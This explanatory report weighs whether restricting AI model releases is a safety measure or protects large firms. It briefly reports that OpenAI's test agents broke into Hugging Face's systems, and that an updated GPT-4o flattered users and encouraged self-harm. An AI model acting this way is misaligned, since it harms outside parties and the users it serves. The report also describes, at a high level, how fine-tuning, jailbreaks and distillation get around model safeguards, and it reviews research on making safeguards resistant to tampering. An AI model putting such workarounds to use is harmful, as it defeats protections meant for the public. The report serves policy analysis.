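# Whether restricting the release of AI models is justified or protects large firms

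## What it means to withhold or restrict a model

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or code in response to a request. The best known are the language models behind chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, have sometimes kept a new model to themselves, released it in steps or let only chosen customers use it. They have cited safety, because a model that is good at writing software may also be good at helping someone break into it. Critics answer that the safety claim is publicity, or that it shields large firms from competitors who give their models away. To judge these arguments, readers need to distinguish the half a dozen things that "releasing a model" can mean.

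### Weights and services

Developers train a language model rather than programming its behaviour line by line. They set up a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers and feed it an enormous amount of text. A training procedure adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the formula predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The final numbers are called weights or parameters. For most purposes they are the model, a large file that anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can run. Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026).

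Most users never have a copy of the model's weights. They use a web page or software that sends requests through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another), and the developer's computers return the answers. The developer can log the requests, limit their number, filter the answers, close an account or replace the model without notice. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines and keep the same version for as long as they like, and the developer can neither monitor their use nor take the file back. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) count this as both a benefit and a risk. The same privacy that protects a hospital's records can also hide fraud.

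A model's safeguards divide along the same line. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to decline harmful requests, and others are separate filters on the developer's servers. When the French firm Mistral opened the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026, it reported an average refusal rate of 96.6% on three tests of harmful requests. It also warned that the protections on its own service do not automatically carry over to copies that customers run themselves, according to the Russian-language news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). So safety scores for a model and for the service around it measure different things. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, treating safeguards more as a property of the whole system, including its interface and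 filters, than of the model alone.

Fine-tuning, which comes up often in the dispute, is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. A law firm might use it to teach a model the style of its contracts, and someone else might use it to remove the model's refusals. Solaiman and her co-authors note that fine-tuning can override safeguards even when the user means no harm, and even on closed models whose developers offer fine-tuning as a service.

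Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains some of the stronger model's ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into small models that can run on a personal computer. Distillation needs only the stronger model's answers, so keeping the weights secret does not by itself prevent it.

### The gradient of release

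Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Her paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels of access.

The most restricted level is the *fully closed* model, no part of which is available outside the developer, or even outside one team there. Current examples are scarce because the public may not know that such a model exists. Every model begins at this level, and outsiders often first hear of one on the day its developer gives others access. Solaiman's examples were Gopher and Imagen, which DeepMind and Google had announced but let nobody else try.

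In a *staged release*, the developer puts out smaller or more limited versions first and fuller ones later, using the time between to watch for misuse and study possible harm. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. A recent case that comes close is Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta first offered without the weights. Meta published the weights on 15 October 2026 under the name Muse Spark Open, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) adds that the model had extra safety training because the weights would be open. Staging depends on the developer keeping later versions from leaking early. Stability AI tried something similar with its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

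With *hosted access*, people use the model through the developer's website or app and can do little more than type requests and read replies. An example is GPT-6 in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began rolling out worldwide on 7 October 2026.

*API access* also lets outsiders build products on the model or run thousands of test questions through it, while the developer still monitors their use. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra this way for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Subscribers can also use it in ChatGPT, so the same model can be available at two levels of access at once.

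A *downloadable* model is one whose weights people can copy. For example, developers may download Amazon's Ergo, alter it and build it into commercial products under a free licence, within Amazon's acceptable use policy. A *fully open* release provides every component, including the training data and training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a fully open national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers.

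At most of these levels, the developer can make access either public or gated. A gated model is available only to people or organisations the developer has picked, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. This report uses "restricted access" to mean gated access. Gating works reasonably well for a hosted model, because the developer can revoke an account, but less well for a downloadable one, because anyone with the file can pass it on.

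According to Solaiman, greater openness anywhere along the gradient makes research and outside audits easier but misuse harder to control. She also plotted the language models of 2018 to 2022 by size and by how their developers had released them. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. She suggested safety as one explanation, since stronger models may call for more care, and also noted how many large companies could build such models and close them. Her chart is consistent with both explanations, and most of the later debate is about finding evidence that supports only one.

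### Open weights, open source and actual access

People often call downloadable models "open source", but the term is usually wrong. In ordinary software, the source code is what a programmer needs to understand and change a program. A model has no exact equivalent. Basdevant and colleagues ask whether the training data should count as the source code of the weights, or whether the weights themselves are what people prefer to modify, and they don't settle the question. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a definition for AI that asks for a detailed account of the training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied it. People still use the term loosely, as in Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), which announced a release of weights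 without the training data. "Open-weight" is a safer term because it means only that anyone can download the weights.

People may be unable to use a model even if it is free to download. This is the main point of the 2025 paper by Solaiman and her co-authors, who distinguish release (whether a component is available) from access (whether a given person has the equipment, skill and documentation to use it). Their figures for Meta's older Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, illustrate the gap. At two bytes per weight, loading the model takes 810 gigabytes of memory, or 11 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, and inputs of the maximum length require a twelfth. At roughly $25,000 each, twelve chips cost $300,000, before servers and electricity. A less precise version with one byte per weight still needs eight chips, or $200,000. By comparison, anyone with a payment card could send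 a million tokens to the closed GPT-4 for $10.

The closed model was therefore often more accessible to a small research group. It is also more accessible to a would-be criminal with few technical skills, who would find a simple web page more useful than a huge file. But the costs of running an open model can fall. Meta says that Muse Spark Open, which has about twice as many weights as Llama 3.1, runs on two Apple desktop computers. Renting machines by the hour is also far cheaper than buying them. The need for hardware is a real barrier, but a poor one to rely on for safety over several years.

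### What a firm can keep back

A firm can separately withhold a model's weights, access to the model, and information about how it was built. OpenAI sells access to GPT-6.2 Astra to millions of potential users but keeps the weights. Amazon gives away Ergo's weights. A company could also publish a long technical paper about a model that no outsider may use.

Information is the easiest of the three to overlook. Solaiman distinguishes information that helps outsiders judge a model's risks, such as evaluation results and descriptions of the training data, from information that helps them rebuild the model, such as training code and settings. Developers may withhold the first kind for reasons of intellectual property, consent or privacy, and the second because of competition, intellectual property or misuse. Outsiders can sometimes work out what a developer withholds. OpenAI had not disclosed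 the sizes of the GPT-3 models in its API, but the research collective EleutherAI worked them out by testing the models from outside.

The separation matters because people can easily stretch an argument for withholding one thing to cover another. The danger that criminals will run an unmonitored copy is a reason to withhold the weights, but it doesn't justify hiding the results of safety tests unless those results would teach someone how to do harm. Critics can make a similar mistake. A company's secrecy about its training data protects it from copyists and perhaps from lawsuits, but that doesn't prove that its limits on access are commercial too.

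As of December 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI withhold the weights of their leading models, though Google and OpenAI have published weights for smaller ones. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai in China release weights, as do Mistral, Meta and, since 1 December, Amazon (2026). A firm that releases some weights may still withhold those of its best model. Meta's Muse Wonder, which ranked fourth in users' blind votes in late November according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), is not the model whose weights Meta released.

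### Justification and motive

The debate over whether restricting a model's release is justified or protects large firms combines two questions. The first is whether the restriction does more good than harm, and the second is why the firm imposed it. People tend to answer the easier question and treat the other as settled.

Consider a company that makes gas boilers and voids the guarantee if an engineer without its own certificate opens the casing. The company sells the certificates, and the engineers who hold them buy its parts. Perhaps a manager wrote the rule for exactly that reason. Carbon monoxide is still poisonous, and a rule that keeps amateurs away from the burner may save lives. The rule is useful and self-serving. Had the company earned nothing from it and adopted it after a fatal leak, it would be useful and sincere. An honest but mistaken fear about a part that cannot leak would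 make it sincere and useless, and if the managers knew the part was harmless and wanted the fees, it would be a racket. A restriction on an AI model can fall into any of the same four boxes:

| | The restriction does more good than harm | The restriction does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm acts from concern about safety** | The firm fears misuse, and the fear is well founded | The firm fears misuse, but people could already do the same harm with other tools, so researchers and customers lose out for little |
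| **The firm acts for commercial advantage** | The firm wants to protect its sales, and the limit also prevents serious harm | The firm wants to protect its sales, and safety is a pretext |

Whether restricting a model is a good idea depends on what the model can do, how much danger its release would add to what people can already do without it (the marginal risk), how soon others will have something equivalent, and what the people shut out lose. The company's motive doesn't change any of these. If a leaked email showed that executives held a model back to keep prices up, it would be strong evidence of their motive, but the restriction could still be a good idea. Likewise, a restriction can be a bad idea even if the company sincerely fears the model, because it may have misjudged the danger.

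Real motives are also mixed. As Solaiman's list of reasons for withholding training code suggests, a single decision can serve secrecy, sales and safety together, and the people who made it may not know which mattered most. The firm also does not always decide alone. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reported that GPT-5.6 became public in July 2026 only after a review by the Trump administration, so explaining that delay means considering the government's motives as well as OpenAI's.

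A developer's motive still matters. When outsiders cannot test a model, much of the case for restricting it rests on the developer's word, which is less reliable if the developer profits from being believed. It is sensible to give such a claim less weight and look for independent evidence, but wrong to conclude that the model must be harmless, because a self-interested developer can still be telling the truth. A firm that restricts a model for profit also has little reason to lift the restriction once the danger has passed.

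## The case for restricting release

People who favour restricting the release of powerful AI models usually give four reasons. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, whereas a developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse and stop it. Some abilities, such as finding flaws in software, are equally useful to attackers and defenders, so defenders should have them first. Finally, a developer can learn from a small or limited release what a full one would do.

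Supporters of restricting release usually make the case only for the most capable models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) give one of the fuller versions in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, and they begin by granting that open release had brought large net benefits for most software and most AI until then.

### No recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights that people were downloading from Hugging Face over three million times a month. If that model turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone switch.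 Seger and colleagues point out that someone who wanted the fault for a harmful purpose would have good reason to keep the old copy.

Some developers who publish model weights also accept that a release can't be undone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Z.ai, call open-weight releases "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because a firm can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. A firm that is unsure how dangerous a model is can keep both options by not releasing the weights yet.

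The argument that a firm should wait while it is unsure, because release is irreversible, could justify waiting forever. Publishing a chemistry textbook is irreversible too, and a firm can always say it is still unsure. Waiting is useful only if someone might learn something in the meantime that would change the decision. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives reason to think there is usually plenty to learn, because a technology's effects are hard to forecast and can change as other tools appear. That seems right, but it supports a delay with a set review date more than an indefinite refusal to release.

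Withheld weights can also be leaked or stolen. Meta at first gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and a week later someone leaked them online. Hosting a model is safer than sharing its weights this way because no user receives the file, though a thief could still break into the developer's servers.

### Safeguards and structured access

According to studies reviewed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), people who run their own copy of a model can leave out the developer's filters and fine-tune away its trained refusals, in some cases for a few hundred dollars. Toh and Jain conclude that we can learn little about the altered copies people use from a safety test of the published model. Tse and colleagues note that not everyone who wants an unrestricted copy needs the skill to make one, because a capable team can do the work once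 and upload the result for everybody else.

Shevlane describes an alternative called *structured access*. He distinguishes the model as a file, which people can copy and alter, from the model as a tool, which people can use without having the file. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the tool. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are in the software, such as trained refusals, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Laboratories that make DNA to order are in a similar position, since they have to screen orders and customers never get the machine.

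His main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its own service. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as picking the keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the doubtful ones case by case. It could also change the rules later.

Publishing only part of a model doesn't allow good uses while preventing bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often gave offensive replies, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for anything. Shevlane argues that the researchers would have faced this problem however much of the model they published.

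Critics reply that hosted models are misused too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that *jailbreaks*, requests worded to get around a model's refusals, still work on heavily protected closed models. Users can also get around the safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some closed developers offer. Toh and Jain answer that the provider can detect such an attack and revoke access, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

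Hosting a model lowers the risk of misuse by a lot for some harms and by very little for others. A fraud campaign needs thousands of messages, so a provider has a fair chance of noticing it and closing the account before the campaign gets far. But Seger and colleagues observe that some harms may need only a few answers from a model, such as when an attacker is looking for a single serious flaw in the software that runs a power grid. In that case, closing the account the next day would not help much.

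Another objection is that structured access gives too much power to developers, who may have a commercial interest in how they use it. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, but someone would have to create that arrangement, and until then developers decide. He also doubts that open release spreads power as evenly as people suppose. Anyone may buy handcuffs, but mainly the police get to use them, and an employee can't install workplace surveillance software on the boss. This point is fair for some uses of AI but weaker for others, such as starting a business.

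### Safeguards that are harder to remove

The case against publishing weights would be much weaker if developers could build safeguards that survive further training. Researchers have made real progress on such safeguards, mostly by changing what a model initially learns.

Safeguards that developers add to a finished model have done badly against hostile fine-tuning. Their inventors often report that a safeguard held through thousands of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once. When other teams attack the same safeguards, the best hold for several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues.

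In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the effect of removing dangerous material from a model's training data. As a stand-in for dangerous biology, they used material that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They flagged suspect documents with a list of key terms, and in some versions a small classifier then checked the flagged ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. *The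 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the finding as grounds for more work on training data.

The result has limits, several of which the team reported. A filtered model could still answer questions on the subject when given a passage containing the answer, as a model with a search tool might be. A second safeguard blocked this, but nothing the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The tests also measured factual knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions, rather than the ability to make a weapon. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which a government or a rich criminal group could easily afford. Finding suitable training text may be a bigger obstacle than the computing, but Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how big.

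*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions what such tests measure. The researchers changed how quickly models relearned a subject without changing the models' training data or outputs, so slow relearning doesn't prove that missing knowledge is the cause.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering. They chose medicine as the unwanted subject, removed medical documents from the training data, and then used some of those documents at intervals during training to push the model away from learning it. With their largest model, of about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to restore the lost ability, by their measure, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering was larger in larger models. But the safeguard was still easy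 to undo, since 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion used to train the model.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to large commercial models. OpenAI reported that even hostile fine-tuning did not bring its gpt-oss models to its threshold for high capability, but Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering the data for those models was ineffective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world performance of open-weight safeguards as a key gap in the evidence.

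The subject matters too, because filtering seems to work best when a developer can cut out a whole field of science. Developers of specialised biology models already rely on it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Computer security is much harder to cut out, because breaking into a system and defending it require largely the same knowledge. So the claim that safeguards on open weights don't last is still mostly true, and it may stay true for hacking longer than for biology.

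### A head start for defenders

That overlap between attack and defence is also the reason to give defenders a powerful model first. If the maintainers of widely used software find a flaw before criminals do, they can repair it quietly.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and restricted its release through *Project Glasswing* (2026). It judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wanted these organisations to start fixing flaws before then.

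Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, whose analysis Seger and colleagues discuss, tentatively conclude that publishing more capable AI models will tend to favour attackers. Programmers have often argued that openness helps defenders, because more people look for flaws and fix them. In Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, whether it does depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist and how easily they spread. These factors favour openness for ordinary software, since attackers would probably have found a flaw themselves and an automatic update can fix it permanently. They favour it less for powerful AI models, because people understand the models poorly and fixes tend to be partial.

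A head start for defenders is most useful against flaws in ordinary software, such as those Mythos finds. A good repair is usually possible, and it protects every user who installs it, including those who never had access to the model. Defenders would need a much longer lead in biology, because no automatic update will protect the public from a new pathogen.

Defenders who aren't given access to a restricted model still lose something. A hospital with its own custom-built records system doesn't benefit when somebody else's program is repaired. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let defenders adapt a model, run it on their own machines and depend less on a few suppliers, which matters to an organisation that can't send its code to another company. Developers can respond by giving more defenders access. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a verification programme through which security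 professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. But this doesn't help defenders who need the weights or whose applications fail. Each new member is also another account that a criminal might take over, so at some point a developer has to choose between protecting more defenders and keeping tighter control of the model.

### Learning from limited releases

The case for learning through staged release dates back to GPT-2 in 2019. Eric Zelikman, then a student at Stanford, defended OpenAI's caution in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He feared that people would use the model to fake public support for a cause, though he didn't think it would "break the internet". He mainly argued that AI researchers should practise making release decisions on a fairly harmless model before they had to make them about a dangerous one. He conceded that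 somebody would probably reproduce GPT-2 within a few months, and that the governments and large companies with most to gain from misusing it could build their own.

However, releasing a small model is a poor way to learn about a large one. Shevlane calls model size a very imprecise control, because the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, not only at the things OpenAI worried about. Tse and colleagues also cite research finding that larger models have a wider gap between what they will do with safeguards and what they can do without them. A firm that studied only the small version would therefore underestimate what someone could do with the large one.

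A better method is to keep the model the same and change who can use it. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, first letting chosen security partners test the model, then opening its API more widely, and publishing the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues suggest that a firm planning to publish weights could first offer fine-tuning on its own servers with few restrictions, to see what people try to do with the model. This should reveal plenty of careless and opportunistic misuse, but someone with a serious plan could behave well until the weights came out.

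Seger and colleagues make staged release one of the alternatives that developers should consider, along with special access for researchers and auditors and more public say in how firms run AI. It is part of a set of five recommendations:

- Developers and governments should accept that some highly capable models will be too risky to open, at least at first.
- Developers should assess the risks rigorously before opening a model, and let their testers fine-tune it, since others will.
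- Developers should look for less risky ways to get the benefits of openness.
- Standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together which parts of a model are safe to publish, instead of treating it as all or nothing.
- Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, through liability law, licences or fines.

The group did not claim that any model existing in 2023 was too risky to release openly, and it expected some restrictions to become unnecessary as society's defences improved. It also warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors and might capture the regulators meant to oversee them.

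### Models that stay inside the firm

None of these recommendations would make a model harmless while its developer still has it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. Limits on who else could use the models did not prevent the attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

Keeping weights secret protects the public from outsiders who would misuse them. It doesn't protect anyone if the developer loses control of its own system, and it may falsely reassure people, who tend to assume that an unreleased model can't hurt them. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than keeping them closed. A firm that calls a model too dangerous to release should therefore tell the public how it contains the model internally.

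### What the argument needs

The case for restricting release is mainly about misuse by outsiders. Suppose, hypothetically, that publishing a model would lead to $10 million a month in damage from computer break-ins, beyond what criminals could do with existing tools. A six-month restriction would avoid $60 million in damage over that period. If software maintainers used those months to fix enough flaws to halve the damage, the restriction would continue to save $5 million a month after it ended. If they fixed nothing, the restriction would only delay the damage.

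The case for delay can disappear under different assumptions. If criminals already have an equally good tool, releasing the model adds almost no damage, so delaying it has almost no benefit. If a competitor publishes an equivalent model after two weeks, the delay saves about $5 million and leaves hardly any time for repairs. The firm has to weigh any remaining benefit against the losses of the researchers, small businesses and uninvited defenders who went without the model. A firm that asks others to accept a restriction on safety grounds should be able to say what danger a release would add, how long it expects to stay ahead, and who is using that time to prepare.

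## The case that safety claims protect large firms

Critics of restricted release doubt that safety is a firm's real reason for it, or at least its main one. They make three charges. The first is that calling a model too dangerous to release is publicity for its power. The second is that limiting access is a product strategy that saves scarce computing power, keeps prices high and makes the model harder to copy. The third is that safety claims lead to regulatory capture, because frightened governments write rules that established firms can meet but their open competitors can't.

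People often conflate the charges that large firms use safety claims to advertise, to lobby, and to keep copyists out. In TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, from 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accuses large companies of spreading fear to win helpful laws, while Ala Shaabana, co-founder of a foundation that promotes open AI, calls the same warnings "all PR". Good evidence for one charge may be useless for the others, because advertising works only if customers hear the warning and lobbying only if legislators do, while a firm can keep copyists out by limiting sales without giving a reason.

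### Fear as advertising

People who warn that AI might destroy humanity often go on building it. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) explains this by citing Brian Phillips, a writer for The Ringer, who argues that overwrought claims, many of them about how destructive AI products could be, have driven the industry from the beginning. Phillips counts Anthropic's refusal to release Claude Mythos to the public in April 2026 as another example. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls the pattern "scare, hype, release" and dates it back seven years, which would make GPT-2 the first case.

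Safety documents can also work as advertising. Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe its training, tests and failures. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares these cards to the list of side effects in a drug advertisement, except that AI companies publish the cards voluntarily. The GPT-4 card gave an alarming account of the model's behaviour but left out the prompts and other help that people had given it. Well-known writers then repeated the account to large audiences, at no cost to OpenAI.

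Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that withholding Mythos serves Anthropic's "safety first" image and stops independent experts from checking the company's claims. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she notes that Anthropic did not compare the model with existing automated security tools or report how often it flagged flaws that weren't there. Earlier, when Anthropic loosened one of its main safety commitments, she described the company as dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

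Khlaaf's version of the publicity accusation could be true even if Phillips's is false. For example, a bank might think Mythos is no better than its rivals and still prefer to buy from a company that looks careful.

Other critics object mainly to the evidence. The security specialist Bruce Schneier likens what Anthropic published to a highlight reel. His *Mythos and Cybersecurity* explains that a model which raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them, so outsiders can't judge Mythos from its successes alone. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, would disregard almost everything AI companies claim about their models until someone has tested it. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, but it doesn't show why Anthropic made the claims, since researchers who were truly frightened by a model might also publish their most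 dramatic examples.

Defenders of Anthropic reply that withholding Mythos would be an expensive way to advertise. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argued that the company was giving up enormous revenue by not selling the model, perhaps enough to bring its yearly total into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* answers that he did not explain where that figure came from. It also suggests that Anthropic may have been building interest in an unfinished model before selling shares to the public, in which case it did not yet have much of a product to sell and gave up much less revenue.

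A restriction that lasts a few weeks could increase demand for a product by making it scarce, but one that lasts a few years would give most of the market to competitors. Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, about two months after announcing Mythos. Anthropic therefore gave up less than Wiblin implied, though a firm that wanted to give defenders a short head start might also have waited about two months.

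Many security experts took the danger seriously. In *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, Nolan (2026) found that some analysts dismissed limited releases as marketing, but most agreed that AI hacking had reached a dangerous point. Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the security company Corridor, called Anthropic's programme for defenders "really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The journalist who interviewed Stamos disclosed that his own fiancé works at Anthropic, and said this was one reason he sought outside opinions. Expert agreement about the danger weakens the claim that Anthropic invented it, but doesn't rule out that Anthropic also enjoyed the attention.

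Warnings that alarm voters may be poor advertising, but they may still win a firm customers, because a head of computer security who hears that a model can break into anything has a reason to want it first. In remarks that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that the public has a negative view of AI and calls this a big problem. He blames a long-standing distrust of companies and governments more than warnings from people like him, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

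### Restriction as product strategy

Each answer from a large model uses chips that could be serving someone else. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that the hard problem for companies that own data centres is this opportunity cost, not the small extra cost of one more answer. Suppose a firm's chips can answer a million requests an hour with its existing model, or 200,000 with a larger new one. If it opened the new model to everybody, it would have to turn away many of its existing customers. It would do better to offer the new model to a few customers who will pay a lot for it. Saying that the model is too dangerous for general release would also make the firm look better than admitting that it had run out of chips.

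On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Pouladian (2026) argued in *The Compute Confession* that the company had limited access mainly because of hardware, and that it had built a model it could not afford to run. A shortage of chips would explain why few people could use Mythos, but not why Anthropic chose those particular people. A firm that only wanted to ration its chips could have sold access to the highest bidders, but Anthropic's list included organisations that maintain free software.

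The software developer David Crawshaw made the related charge in 2026 that a firm offering its best model only under contracts with large customers can negotiate prices one customer at a time and commit buyers for longer than a monthly subscription would. Small companies that would have paid the public price for that model have to use a weaker one.

Distillation gives firms another reason to restrict access. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (2026), Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, says that OpenAI and Anthropic have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, while open competitors, mostly Chinese, distil those models and offer something similar for free. If the free version is good enough, customers have little reason to pay for the original. Restricting access to a smaller group of users known to the developer gives copyists fewer chances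 to collect the outputs they need.

The programmer Armin Ronacher compares such restrictions to Apple's limits on what people can do with their own phones, which Apple presents as protection. He argues that Anthropic has every financial incentive to restrict Mythos and Fable, and that it presents the restrictions as matters of safety and national security. He also finds it unfair that companies train their models on public works and then stop open-source developers from learning from those models. But he accepts that some of the restrictions may be defensible. A limit on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, could be one of them, because if distillation can reproduce a model's hacking skill without its safeguards, the limit protects the public as well as the firm's sales.

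### Sincere belief that suits the business

Thompson sympathises with people who call Anthropic's warnings marketing, but he doesn't think the company is lying. He found Fable impressive and thought a cautious release was justified. He thinks Anthropic's leaders believe they are unusually worried about very powerful AI and are therefore the right people to build and control it. The policies that follow from this belief repeatedly benefit the company's business.

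He expects Anthropic to increasingly offer its models through its own products for particular kinds of work, and to restrict other companies' use of its API. Anthropic would then deal directly with users, who would find it harder to leave, and it would describe the change as a safety measure. He sees Anthropic's decision to keep records of customers' use of Fable for 30 days similarly. Anthropic said it needed the records to catch people getting around the safeguards and that it wouldn't train on them, but the records would be very valuable for training if it changed its mind.

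A firm's safety measures can come to serve its commercial interests without anyone planning it. Suppose staff sincerely propose twenty safety measures, ten of which would also help sales. Managers who are short of time and money will probably approve more of the profitable ten. After several years, nearly all of the firm's safety measures will make money, and they will look like a pretext to outsiders even though staff proposed them sincerely. Thompson compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users and has often been right. He worries more about Anthropic, because people who are sure of their good intentions may feel entitled to a great deal of power, and because he can avoid Apple by not buying its phones.

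Thompson's account is more plausible than simple fraud, but harder to test. A private message in which an executive worries about the danger would be strong evidence against fraud, but Thompson expects such messages, so finding one would not count against Thompson's account.

### Rules that rivals cannot meet

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He added that lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers.

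Tangermann writes in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* that Yann LeCun, then a senior executive at Meta, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun thought control of AI by a few companies was a bigger threat than the disasters the three men warned about, and he wanted AI systems to be open source so that everyone could contribute to them. He had an interest as well, since Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models and rules against open release would have hurt the company.

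In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a firm might profit from rules that also cost it money. A firm that sells below cost to ruin its competitors loses money immediately and may never get it back. If it can raise their costs instead, they have to charge more or sell less, and it can take some of their customers or raise its own prices straight away. The firm gains if the extra income is greater than any increase in its own costs, even if its rivals stay in business.

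Suppose a new law requires every developer of AI models to pay for tests, audits and legal advice, which cost $5 million a year whatever the developer's size. A large firm with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025% of its revenue on complying. A small firm with revenue of $8 million would have to spend 62.5%. If the small firm had been making a profit of $800,000 a year, it would lose $4.2 million a year instead and would probably close.

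The large firm gains from the law only if enough small firms close. Suppose two such firms close, half of their combined revenue of $16 million moves to the large firm, and it keeps a quarter of that as profit. It earns an extra $2 million, less than the $5 million it spends on complying. If ten small firms close, it earns an extra $10 million and is $5 million better off. A large firm should therefore support the law only if it has enough small rivals or expects to have them soon. The advantage disappears if lawmakers exempt small developers or make the cost rise with revenue.

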